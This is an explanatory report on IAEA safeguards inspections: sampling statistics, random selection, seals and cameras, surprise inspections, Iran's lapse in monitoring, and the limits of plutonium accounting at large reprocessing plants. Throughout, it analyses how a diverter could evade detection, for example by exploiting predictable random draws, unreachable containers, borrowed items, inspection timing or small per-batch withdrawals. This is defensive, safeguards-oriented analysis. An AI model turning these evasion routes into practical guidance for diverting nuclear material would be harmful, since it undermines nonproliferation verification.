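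A diverter has other options against the camera, such as taking pins from the edges of an assembly or from under the lifting handle. The operator also supplies the fuel history used to predict the light, so a false history could make a defective assembly match its prediction. The fork detector, an older instrument that measures radiation from the sides of an assembly, also relies on the operator's data. Tiitta, Saarinen and Tarvainen found that it could detect the loss of about 20% of the pins from boiling-water reactor fuel if those data were reliable. Without them, it could miss the removal of half the pins in some arrangements.

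Deliberate deception also breaks the corrected formula's assumption that each falsified item has an independent chance of being recognized. Suppose a diverter falsifies 14 of the 2,500 assemblies in the pond. If the tomograph recognizes each with an independent probability of 0.5, doubling the sample from 379 to 758 restores a 90% detection probability. But if there is a 50% chance that the substitute pins go undetected by the tomograph every time, the detection probability can't exceed 50%, even if inspectors measure every assembly.

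## Inspection practice: keeping the selection random and the items unchanged

The detection probability depends on how inspectors carry out the plan as well as on how many items they check. Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, give three conditions for drawing conclusions about a whole stock from a random sample. Every item must be available for selection. The operator must declare each item's content before knowing which items the inspectors will check. Nobody may change a selected item before it is measured. If any condition fails, the detection probability can fall to zero, however large the sample.

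### From the list to the measurement

In the store of 360 containers of plutonium powder, inspectors check 48 to have a 95% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss. Before the draw, the operator gives them a list of each container's identity number and declared content, and they keep a copy that the operator can't change. Otherwise, an operator who had emptied 22 containers could wait for the draw and correct the entries for any that were selected. On average, about three of the 22 would be in the sample, so these corrections would lower the declared total by only about 1.1 kg.

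Next, the inspectors count the containers and compare their identity numbers with the list. If a diverter removes 22 containers without replacing them, the count is 22 short, so a careful diverter leaves empty containers or dummies in their place. The count can also reveal containers that are in the store but not on the list. Inspectors can't draw these for the sample because they have no number on the list.

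The inspectors then draw 48 numbers, find the containers and measure them. This can take days, during which the operator could refill an empty container or swap it for a full one. In Fishbone and colleagues' trial at an American fuel plant, inspectors put temporary seals on the chosen items and made most of the measurements after the first day.

### Drawing the numbers

The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) rules out choosing only items that are easy to reach and warns inspectors against relying on their own judgment to pick a random sample. If inspectors always take their 48 containers from the 180 in the front rows, a diverter who empties 22 containers at random without knowing this runs the same risk as before, but one who knows will empty only containers at the back and always escape detection.

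The simplest method in the manual is a printed table of random four-digit numbers. In the manual's example, the inspector numbers the containers from 1 to 360, starts anywhere in the table and reads down, using the last three digits of each entry and ignoring anything above 360. The inspector needs 51 usable numbers to get 48 different containers because three come up twice. For items in stacks, a computer can print instructions to skip two items, check one, skip 12, check one, and so on. Inspectors can bring such a list with them, but the manual says not to reuse it at the same facility.

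The manual also describes a method for a pocket calculator, and its example shows how a draw can look random without being random. The inspector chooses a three-digit decimal, such as 0.298, and multiplies it by 997. The fractional part of the result is 0.106, and half of that is 0.053, so the first container is number 53. Repeating the steps with 0.106 gives number 341, and the inspector continues in the same way.

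The numbers in this example (53, 341, 69, 293, 121 and so on) are all one more than a multiple of four, and none ends in 5. With this starting number, the inspector can therefore pick from only 72 of the 360 containers. Any other three-digit starting number also excludes at least half of the containers. If the numbering follows the operator's own list, a diverter who knows the method can empty 22 containers whose numbers are multiples of four. Five out of eight starting numbers never lead to any of these, so the diverter escapes detection about 63% of the time instead of 4%. A starting number with more digits avoids the problem, because the pattern then appears only in final digits that the inspector ignores.

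### Items that inspectors can't reach

Suppose 36 of the 360 containers, or 10%, are out of reach behind other equipment. If their placement is unrelated to any diversion, the obstruction does little harm. Inspectors who skip the unreachable containers in their sample check about 43 on average instead of 48, and the chance of missing a diversion rises from 3.9% to nearly 6%. If they draw replacements, the chance returns to 3.9%.

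The operator decides where the containers stand, and so which ones inspectors can't reach. The 36 unreachable containers hold 13.5 kg of plutonium. A diverter can take the goal amount of 8 kg from 22 of them, and inspectors would not detect it even if they checked all 324 reachable containers.

Even ten unreachable containers weaken the plan, because a diverter can empty those and then needs only 12 more from the rest of the store. The planned 48 checks would miss this diversion about 17% of the time, and inspectors would need 77 checks to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The risk depends on how much material the unreachable items hold compared with the goal amount, so the percentage of items out of reach is a poor guide to it. In the stratum of 12,000 uranium feed containers, 75 unreachable containers are only 0.6% of the stock but are enough to hide the loss of 1,500 kg.

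The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists obstructing access as a way to conceal diversion, but some limits on access are legitimate. On routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" and may consult the operator's records. A state can ask for further limits in unusual circumstances, but it must then promptly arrange with the agency how inspectors can still do their job. The Director General reports each such arrangement to the Board of Governors.

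Ignoring a container is no safer when the operator has a good reason for refusing access to it. Inspectors can return later, verify it in another way or ask the operator to move it. If none of these is possible, they have to treat its contents as unverified.

### Borrowing between sites

Suppose two stores in the same country hold identical containers. A diverter takes 22 from the first store, replaces them with 22 from the second when inspectors are due, and returns the borrowed containers after the inspection. Inspectors who measured every container in the first store and then every container in the second would find nothing wrong, because they would have counted the same 22 containers twice.

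The agency counters this by inspecting both stores simultaneously or within a short period. The 22 containers can then be in only one of them. The other store is either 22 containers short or has dummies, which the random sample can detect with the planned probability. The stores can be at different types of facility, since a reactor could borrow fresh fuel assemblies from the plant that makes them.

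Simultaneous inspections require a team at each site, and a diverter can still borrow items from sites that aren't being inspected. If ten plants use interchangeable items, inspecting two at once leaves eight to borrow from. Surprise inspections give a diverter less time to borrow items, and under the IAEA's glossary they can replace simultaneous inspections at fuel fabrication plants.

### Choosing the days at random

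Operators normally know when inspectors are coming. Under the standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. But paragraph 84 allows it to carry out "without advance notification a portion of the routine inspections", following the principle of random sampling.

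The calculation is similar to the one for containers, with days in place of items. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, consider a centrifuge plant whose operator secretly uses some of its capacity to enrich undeclared uranium. The hidden capacity is a fifth of what the operator declares, and it takes 19 days to produce one significant quantity, 75 kg of uranium-235. The operator avoids the two weeks of the annual inventory, which leaves 351 possible days. If inspectors recognize the undeclared cylinders whenever they arrive during those 19 days, the detection probability with r random inspections is

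1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

Thirteen inspections a year give a detection probability of just over 50%, and reaching 90% would take 42. Slower production is easier to detect. At half the rate, the operator needs 37 days, and seven inspections a year are enough for a 50% chance of detection.

The formula assumes that the operator can't predict when the next inspection will come. But an operator who knows that the agency makes exactly 13 random inspections a year can count them, and after the thirteenth, no more will come that year. There is a 49% chance that at least 19 days of the year will be left, so an operator who waits for this opportunity gets it about every other year. The agency could prevent this by drawing lots each day to decide whether to inspect, but the number of inspections would then vary from year to year.

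### Declarations filed before anyone knows of an inspection

A fuel plant can make an assembly after one inspection and ship it before the next, so inspectors never have a chance to select it, even if their visits are a surprise. For short notice random inspections, the operator therefore commits to declaring each item in a "mailbox", a record that staff can't alter later, before they know whether inspectors will come. Staff must then keep the item on site for an agreed time. If inspectors find during random inspections that the declarations are accurate, they can draw conclusions about all the items, including those that came and went between visits.

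Fishbone and colleagues tested this in 1993 at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina that made reactor fuel. The mailbox was a computer in a sealed metal case, and staff could enter data only by diskette. In six months, they filed about 2,700 entries covering some 1,000 fuel assemblies. They filed about 80% of the entries one day after the event. Another 15% or so came three days after, because nobody filed at weekends. Only about ten assemblies were first declared on the day staff packed them for shipment.

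IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced eight times. They needed about three hours to identify the assemblies to check, including more than an hour waiting for the plant's own inventory list. On average, 160 assemblies were in stock, about 24 of them still within the agreed holding time. The inspectors measured about five of these 24 on each visit, or 40 out of 1,000 over the whole trial. If five assemblies had been falsified, the inspectors would have had only about an 18% chance of measuring one of them. The trial was meant to test whether the procedure was practical. Fishbone and colleagues point out that even a low probability improves on scheduled inspections that leave part of the production uncovered.

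The holding time proved harder to keep. Assemblies were supposed to stay for seven days at first and four days in July and August, but about 20% stayed for four days or fewer, and some for only one. With eight random inspections in six months, an assembly that stays seven days has about a 27% chance of being present for at least one inspection, compared with 4% for an assembly that stays one day. An operator who can decide which assemblies leave early can therefore make the falsified ones less likely to be inspected by removing them first.

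The IAEA used a faster version from December 1997 to July 1998 at the Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in the United States, where the operator was diluting highly enriched uranium from surplus US military stocks. *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (Aronson and Gordon, 2000) describes the arrangements. Staff worked around the clock and had to declare each cylinder as soon as possible after connecting or disconnecting it. To correct a mistake, they filed a new entry that gave the date and time of the old one. Two cameras and scales under the cylinders recorded what happened at the nine connection points, so the operator couldn't easily swap a cylinder after learning that inspectors had arrived.

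### Unannounced access to centrifuge halls

At centrifuge enrichment plants, inspectors also need to see the halls where the machines run, because an operator could rearrange the machines to make highly enriched uranium, but operators want to keep the technology secret. According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed an agreed approach for more than a decade.

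The project Walker describes brought together the countries with centrifuge technology, the IAEA and the European inspectorate Euratom. In 1983 they agreed on limited frequency unannounced access, under which operators let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. They expected four to 12 such visits a year at plants with an enrichment capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Inspectors can look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. The arrangement applies to plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less.

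Twelve visits a year may be too few at today's largest plants. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculate in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that reconfiguring one 500-tonne unit of a 4,000-tonne plant could yield 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month, the first in about two days. If the twelve visits are on random dates, there is about a 6% chance that at least one falls within a given two-day period, and a 36% chance that none falls within a given 30-day period. Inspectors may still detect the production afterward from altered pipes or traces of highly enriched uranium, but the agency aims to detect it within a month.

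A surprise visit can also reveal changes that nobody was sampling for. In January 2023, inspectors on such a visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant found modifications that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

### Operators' objections

Holding items for inspection takes up space and delays deliveries. Westinghouse missed its planned holding times because of the plant's operational needs. Operators can shorten the holding time if they accept more inspections, as Boyer and colleagues show for a 1,000-tonne enrichment plant with a 50% detection target:

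| Random inspections a year | Days the operator holds each cylinder | Days per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 |
| 18 | 11 | 2 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives about 200 in every row, so halving the number of inspections roughly doubles the holding time. Boyer and colleagues consider 10 to 14 inspections acceptable to both sides. They choose 14 because detecting the undeclared production in their example takes at least 13.

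Surprise inspections also interrupt staff, who have to produce lists and escort inspectors without warning. At Portsmouth, inspectors could arrive at any hour, including on holidays. The plan allowed about an hour to let them in during working hours and up to three hours at other times. In return, operators may get fewer visits overall. According to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA was visiting centrifuge plants up to 17 to 21 times a year without being able to detect undeclared production of low-enriched uranium. Their plan has 15 visits, including the annual inventory, and inspectors would enter the centrifuge halls during some of them. In *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant*, on the Japanese experience, Osabe and Okamura also expect fewer interim inspections, but only if the method works ideally.

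Safety and commercial secrecy are harder to trade off against the number of visits. When inspectors use the wider access that an additional protocol gives them, a state can request "managed access" to meet safety or security requirements or protect sensitive information. It might ask inspectors to keep away from a hazardous area, or it might cover a piece of equipment. But these arrangements must still let the agency do the work needed to provide credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

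## How seals and cameras reduce the number of items to remeasure

When inspectors return to the store of 360 plutonium containers after a month, they can rely on their earlier measurements only if they have evidence that nobody has opened or moved the containers since. Seals and cameras can provide this evidence, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. Without it, the inspectors have to measure a new sample of 48 containers.

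### Containment and surveillance

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines containment as the structural features of a building, container or piece of equipment that prevent anyone from reaching or moving the items inside undetected. Inspectors usually add a seal, which only has to show whether somebody has opened the container, so it doesn't need to be strong. On each visit, inspectors have to examine the seal, its fastening and the container, since a seal on the lid won't show whether a diverter has cut through the base.

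Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors use each one only once. They identify it by its number and unique markings, either on site with a reader or at the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Active seals have a battery-powered circuit that records every opening and closing of a loop, such as a fiber-optic cable. The agency can read some of them remotely.

Surveillance is observation by inspectors or recording devices such as cameras. Radiation detectors at a doorway can also show whether nuclear material has passed through. IAEA figures in a 2021 American Nuclear Society conference file list 24,800 seals, 1,563 cameras and 137 remotely monitored facilities. Those 137 are about a tenth of all the facilities and other locations under safeguards.

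An alarm from one of these devices doesn't prove that material is missing. Staff may have broken a seal by accident or in an emergency, in which case the agency expects to hear about it by the fastest means available. Inspectors measure the material again to determine whether any is missing.

Some material is difficult to remeasure. Once an operator has welded spent fuel assemblies into a storage canister, inspectors can't put them through a tomograph one at a time. For such material, the IAEA normally uses dual containment and surveillance, for instance a seal on the canister and a camera aimed at it. Two sources of evidence increase confidence in the result and reduce the need to measure the material again. The agency can also use software to compare the operator's declarations with its own instrument data before the welding starts, while inspectors can still check the fuel.

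Seals and cameras matter most where measurements are weakest. ESARDA (2021) notes that if inspectors make only qualitative measurements at a facility, or none, nobody can determine a detection probability for it, so containment and surveillance become more important.

### A store before and after sealing

Suppose the operator regularly uses 60 of the 360 plutonium containers and keeps the other 300 in long-term storage. Inspectors visit every month, in line with the IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium separated from spent fuel, and want a 95% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss. Without seals, they make 48 measurements on each visit, or 576 a year.

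With seals, they measure 48 containers on the first visit as before and then seal the 300 in storage. On each later visit, they treat the two groups as separate strata:

1. For the 60 unsealed containers, the standard formula gives 7.86, so they measure 8.
2. For the 300 sealed containers, the same formula gives 39.3, so they check 40 seals. If a diverter has opened 22 of these containers, there is a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one of them.
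3. They also remeasure a few sealed containers. The 2022 glossary's account of seals gives no detection target for this step, so suppose they choose 20%, the IAEA's low level. The formula gives 300 × (1 − 0.8^(0.375/8)) = 3.12, so they remeasure 4.

By the product rule, splitting the theft between the two strata doesn't help the diverter.

| | No seals | 300 sealed, some remeasured | 300 sealed, none remeasured |
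|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements on each later visit | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| Seal checks on each later visit | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Measurements in the first year | 576 | 180 | 136 |
| Seal checks in the first year | 0 | 440 | 440 |

Sealing cuts the number of measurements in the first year by more than two-thirds, but the total number of checks on each visit rises from 48 to 52. Inspectors therefore save time only if checking a seal is quicker than measuring a container. If they can read active seals remotely, they can check all 300 instead of a sample.

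Remeasuring four containers can expose a diversion that took place before the sealing, even when the seals are intact. Suppose a diverter had emptied 22 of the 300 containers before the first visit. The first sample of 48 would miss them all 3.9% of the time, and inspectors would then seal the empty containers. Later seal checks could not reveal the loss. But each later sample of four has a 26% chance of including an empty container, and eleven such samples together have a 97% chance, provided inspectors draw a new random sample each time.

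American operators must also verify the presence of certain sealed or otherwise protected items "on a statistical sampling basis", under a US rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Item monitoring*. The rule covers weapons-usable material that the operator has measured, with independent confirmation, and then sealed or placed in a vault or similarly protected area.

### When all the seals fail together

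The 96% figure assumes that inspectors recognize every seal that a diverter has opened. If they had an independent 90% chance of recognizing each one, they could compensate by checking 44 seals instead of 40. But a diverter who can open and close one of the 22 seals without leaving a trace can probably do the same to the rest, in which case checking more seals would not help.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the diverter can defeat every seal of this type. The probability that 40 seal checks miss the diversion is then 10% plus 3.8% of the remaining 90%, or 13.4%. Checking all 300 seals lowers it only to 10%.

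Remeasurement is more useful here because it exposes an empty container even if the seal looks intact. Four remeasurements reduce the chance of a miss from 13.4% to 9.9%, and 13 reduce it to just under 5%. If the diverter's method were certain to work, inspectors would need about 40 measurements, as many as they would without seals.

The 10% is an assumption, and planners can't derive it from the number of seals. Before the IAEA authorizes equipment, its own staff or outside experts assess the equipment's vulnerability. This assessment can reveal weaknesses, but it can't establish how likely a state is to know of one that the reviewers missed. If somebody has compromised a component critical to the equipment's security, the agency can't use the resulting data to draw independent conclusions.

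A camera outage is another failure that can affect many containers at once, since one camera may cover the whole store. A camera that works 99.9% of the time is off for nearly nine hours a year. That may be long enough to remove 22 containers, especially if the operator controls the power supply and can choose when the outage happens. The agency can limit the risk by having equipment regularly transmit data on its condition, so technicians learn of a fault before the next inspection.

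A second device helps only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. If a seal and a camera each have an independent 10% chance of missing a diversion, both miss it only 1% of the time. Two cameras on the same power supply may both fail almost as often as a single camera would.

After an outage, inspectors who relied on cameras alone can treat the 300 containers as unverified and measure 40 of them. This restores the 95% detection probability, as long as they have a current list and can reach every container.

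### The lapse of monitoring in Iran

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge over both equipment and nuclear material in Iran. That continuity weakened gradually after February 2021, when Iran stopped implementing the 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear program. When Iran did not respond to requests for access to monitoring equipment, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board of Governors that the agency's confidence had been declining, according to Crisis Group.

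In June 2022, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 agreement. The Egyptian Gazette reported that the equipment included 27 cameras, and that Grossi expected to lose continuity of knowledge within three to four weeks. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA confirms that it lost this continuity for centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and considers the loss impossible to reverse. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they have no independent record of how many it made, so they can't tell whether any are missing.

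The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked the country's nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. The full 440.9 kg contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

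Without seals, sampling would save little work in checking Iran's uranium stock. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, estimates that the uranium could fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a meter long. If there are 16 equal cylinders, each contains about 16.5 kg of uranium-235, and a diverter needs only two to get 25 kg. For a 90% detection probability, the standard formula requires inspectors to measure 13 of the 16. If the cylinders had intact seals and inspectors remeasured at a 20% detection probability, three would be enough.

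Before drawing a sample, inspectors need access, updated design information and Iran's overdue report on the affected facilities. They could then compare the report with their own records from shortly before the attacks. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, writes that those records include an accurate count of tagged cylinders by quantity and enrichment level.

But inspectors may not find all the cylinders intact. Rauf warns that the attacks may have dispersed some of the uranium, and that inspectors may face unexploded ordnance and chemical and radiation hazards. One significant quantity is about 42 kg of the 60% enriched uranium, or 9% of the stock. If more than 9% were dispersed and impossible to measure, inspectors couldn't rule out the diversion of a significant quantity, even if they accounted for everything else.

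Satellite images can't restore continuity of knowledge either. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images don't show what the vehicles carried, and the agency asked to verify the inventory inside.

Iran let inspectors back into its undamaged facilities after the 2025 attacks. By late February, they had visited all of these at least once, except one under construction that contained no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped. They resumed at the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June. That month, the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) that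 it could not provide any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium stockpile.

The situation had not improved by November 2026. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know exactly where an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 attacks was, or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran said talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also wanted the agency to protect confidential information, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear program. The IAEA suggested "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

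The United States, Britain, France and Germany rejected Iran's position at a Board meeting on November 19, citing Grossi's view that there was no technical obstacle to access (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By then, inspectors had been unable to verify the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, well beyond the one-month goal.

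## Large processing plants: where sampling cannot meet the target

Inspectors can seal a drum of plutonium powder or select it for a random sample, but they can't do either with plutonium dissolved in acid and moving through pipes. The IAEA calls plants that process nuclear material in loose form, such as liquid or powder, bulk-handling facilities. The largest handle so much plutonium that normal measurement error can be several times the goal amount.

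### From fuel assemblies to liquid

A reprocessing plant recovers plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Staff chop up the fuel assemblies, dissolve the fuel in nitric acid, separate the plutonium from the uranium and waste, and convert the plutonium to powder. Inspectors can count the assemblies at the start and the cans of powder at the end. In between, the plutonium is in tanks, pipes and glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for handling it).

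The reactor's operator has only calculated how much plutonium each assembly contains. The first accurate measurement comes when the dissolved fuel reaches an input tank. Staff measure the volume of liquid, have a laboratory analyze a small sample, and multiply the two results. Any error in either result therefore becomes an error in the declared amount.

Because of such errors, the material unaccounted for (MUF) in a plant's balance is almost never zero. Even the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, accepts in its *Data* that inputs and outputs cannot balance exactly at a plant that processes large amounts of plutonium.

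### Eight kilograms out of 6,600

Japan has been building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Takubo and von Hippel (2023), in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, cite the Japanese utilities' estimate that it would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year from 800 tonnes of spent fuel. That is 825 significant quantities. *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials* gives 8 tonnes.

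The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives 1% as the expected standard deviation of a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant. For Rokkasho, 1% of 6,600 kg is 66 kg, or just over eight significant quantities. With a 5% false alarm probability, a loss has to be 3.29 times the standard deviation, or 217 kg (27 significant quantities), to have a 95% chance of detection.

The table applies the same 1% to smaller amounts. The first row is WAK, a German plant that operated from 1971 to 1990 and produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year, according to Ehinger and Johnson's *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009). The next two rows come from the Rokkasho operator's current plan, reported in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026).

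| Plant and period | Plutonium processed | Standard deviation of the balance | Loss with a 95% chance of detection | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAK, one year | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg | 85% |
| Rokkasho, first half-year | 600 kg | 6 kg | 20 kg | 38% |
| Rokkasho, fiscal 2030 | 3,200 kg | 32 kg | 105 kg | 8% |
| Rokkasho, full capacity | 6,600 kg | 66 kg | 217 kg | 6% |

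A 6% chance of detection is barely above the 5% false alarm probability, so the test is almost useless. For a 95% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss at full capacity, the standard deviation would have to be 2.4 kg, or 0.037% of the plutonium processed. That is 1/27 of the standard deviation the IAEA expects.

The problem is worse at larger plants, because the goal amount stays at 8 kg while the error grows with throughput. A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study considers a conceptual plant that would process 3,000 tonnes of fuel a year. If its fuel contained the same share of plutonium as Rokkasho's, the standard deviation of the error would be about 250 kg.

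### Errors that more samples cannot reduce

More samples would help if the errors were mostly random. Suppose Rokkasho's staff measure the year's plutonium in 400 batches of 16.5 kg each. Each measurement has a random error of 1%, or 165 g, and all 400 share a systematic error of 0.3%, perhaps from a slightly miscalibrated tank. Over the year, the random errors add up to 3.3 kg and the systematic error to 19.8 kg.

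Together they give a standard deviation of 20.1 kg. Measuring every batch four times would halve the random part but lower the total only to 19.9 kg. The sample cannot be enlarged, because these measurements already cover every batch. The 0.3% is much better than the 1% in the IAEA's glossary, but a loss would still have to reach 66 kg for a 95% chance of detection.

A much smaller bias is enough to hide one significant quantity. If the input tank reads 0.12% low, each batch contains 20 g more plutonium than the records show. Over the year's 400 batches, 8 kg enters the plant unrecorded, and an operator who knows this can remove it and the accounts will still balance. An operator could also take 20 g from each batch without relying on any bias. The loss from each batch would be about an eighth of the random error, and a test on the annual total would detect the combined loss only 11% of the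 time.

If inspectors recalibrated the tank every month and each calibration had an independent error, the twelve errors would partly cancel out, and the loss that inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting would fall from 66 kg to about 22 kg. But recalibration would not remove every error. At WAK, inspectors learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, which removed small particles of undissolved fuel. Ehinger and Johnson write that the plutonium in these particles was thought to contribute to the plant's discrepancies, and that the amounts were certainly very small but almost impossible to quantify. Analyzing more filtered samples would still have missed this plutonium.

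### Shortages at Tokai and a leak at THORP

A plutonium fuel plant at Japan's older nuclear complex at Tokai had a large shortage in its plutonium accounts. On May 10, 1994, after criticism from an American group, officials admitted that about 70 kg had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a spokesman for the operator said.

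The 70 kg is nearly nine significant quantities, or about 4 kg per glove box. A random sample of the plant's containers could not have found it, because every container might have matched its declared content. Inspectors had to measure the dust in place or wait for staff to recover it. If instruments can measure dust inside equipment to within 10%, the uncertainty on 70 kg is 7 kg, which is almost one significant quantity. The case shows that a plant can run with a shortage large enough to hide a diversion, though it is no evidence that anyone diverted plutonium.

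In January 2003, the Japanese government reported a different shortage at the Tokai reprocessing plant, whose accounts were 206 kg of plutonium short after about 25 years of operation, an average of one significant quantity a year. An official quoted by the newspaper Dawn presumed that 94 kg had gone into waste water without being measured, and said that another 29 kg had decayed into a different element. The official suggested that some of the remaining 83 kg was stuck to fuel tubes or mixed with other waste, and that the original plutonium estimates might have been wrong.

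The ministry denied that anyone had illegally removed plutonium. Its explanations are plausible, since the decay is predictable and waste is hard to measure. But an operator hiding a diversion could give the same explanations for the rest, and analyzing more samples from the product tanks would not show whether plutonium had been diverted.

In an accident at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, a pipe broke and leaked about 83,000 liters of dissolved fuel, containing some 160 kg of plutonium, into a sealed concrete cell. Staff found the liquid with a camera in April 2005, after the accounts showed less material reaching the measuring tanks than the fuel should have contained. The pipe had probably been leaking for about eight months. The operator later recovered the liquid.

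Accounting helped expose this loss, but the loss was 20 significant quantities and took far longer to discover than the three months the IAEA allows for plutonium in irradiated material. More samples from the measuring tanks would have measured only the liquid that reached them. Nobody was falsifying records, but a diverter could have understated the plutonium in the incoming fuel, which would have made the shortage look smaller.

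### The dispute over large plants

Critics conclude that such plants can't be safeguarded to the IAEA's own standard. After the 1994 disclosure, the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington asked the US State Department to seek the closure of the Tokai fuel plant "until the integrity of safeguards is restored" (The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*). *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* argues that the vast flows of plutonium through commercial plants will attract anyone who wants a small stockpile of weapons, and that states should forbid such activities unless there are highly credible assurances that inspectors can detect all significant diversions. Greenpeace, which opposed Rokkasho, circulated a report on the plant's safeguards called "Planning for failure" (Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk*).

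Safeguards specialists accept much of the arithmetic. Ehinger and Johnson write that the throughput and measurement capabilities of Barnwell, a large American plant built in the 1970s, made it difficult to meet the IAEA's detection goals. Barnwell could process 5 tonnes of fuel a day for 200 to 250 days a year, more than Rokkasho can. It never operated commercially because the United States suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977.

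If the IAEA used its option to set a larger goal amount and chose 217 kg for Rokkasho, inspectors could meet a 95% detection target for that amount. But 217 kg is enough plutonium for about 27 bombs, and the probability of detecting the loss of 8 kg would still be 6%.

Critics disagree with the agency and operators about how much other safeguards can add to the annual balance. The agency and operators rely on more frequent balances, continuous inspection, unattended instruments, on-site laboratories and checks of the plant's design. Critics want assurance about each significant quantity, but for most of these measures nobody can calculate a detection probability from published data.

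### Closing the balance more often

In near-real-time accountancy, the operator estimates the balance every few weeks or more often, without shutting the plant down to clean it out. At full capacity, Rokkasho would process about 550 kg of plutonium a month. If the error is again 1%, the standard deviation of a monthly balance is 5.5 kg instead of 66 kg.

An 8 kg theft within one month then has a 42% chance of triggering an alarm. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false alarm probability, produce an average of 0.6 false alarms a year. If inspectors want no more than one every 20 years, they have to raise the threshold, which lowers the chance of detecting the 8 kg theft to about 12%. At that threshold, a theft within one month would have to be about 24 kg to have a 95% chance of detection. That is still three significant quantities, but far less than 217 kg. The real figure would be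 somewhat higher, because staff also have to estimate how much plutonium is inside the process at the end of each month.

Monthly balances help inspectors detect large, sudden losses in time, but they do much less to detect a slow theft. A diverter who spreads 8 kg over a year takes 0.67 kg a month, about an eighth of the standard deviation. Inspectors can add up the twelve results, but if the same systematic errors recur every month, the total is as uncertain as a single annual balance.

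### Watching the process

Inspectors can also look for the act of removing plutonium. When they first visited a reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969, they mostly watched the operator's staff take measurements and copied the readings. At WAK, they were on duty or on call around the clock. They recorded the levels in 25 tanks from the operator's paper charts and used these records to resolve discrepancies. The operator produced the charts, but Ehinger and Johnson argue that coordinating false readings across several of them would have taken great effort. They also found WAK easier to understand than newer plants, because inspectors could see trends on the charts at a glance instead of searching through databases.

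Rokkasho is too large for inspectors to watch in the same way. Instruments monitor the solutions in its tanks automatically, so inspectors can compare each transfer with the operator's declaration. A diverter who drained 8 kg from a tank at once would probably leave a visible drop in its level. Small withdrawals are harder to see, but the diverter would have to make many of them. If a diverter took 20 g from each of 400 batches and each removal had an independent 1% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one would be about 98%.

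This is the best argument that monitoring can detect what accounting can't. But the 1% is only an illustration, and the removals are unlikely to be independent. A diverter who has found a route that no instrument covers can use it 400 times at no extra risk. The monitoring data also have to be authentic, since an operator who could alter the signals could hide every removal.

Design checks are meant to find such routes. Inspectors compare the pipes and tanks with the operator's drawings during construction, before radioactive liquid makes many areas inaccessible. Operators once didn't have to submit design information until six months before a plant opened. By then it was already built, so any instruments the IAEA recommended had to be added afterward. Ehinger and Johnson count early involvement in the design as one of the main lessons of 30 years of inspections. But a design check can't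 give a probability that no hidden route exists, and the operator may modify the plant later.

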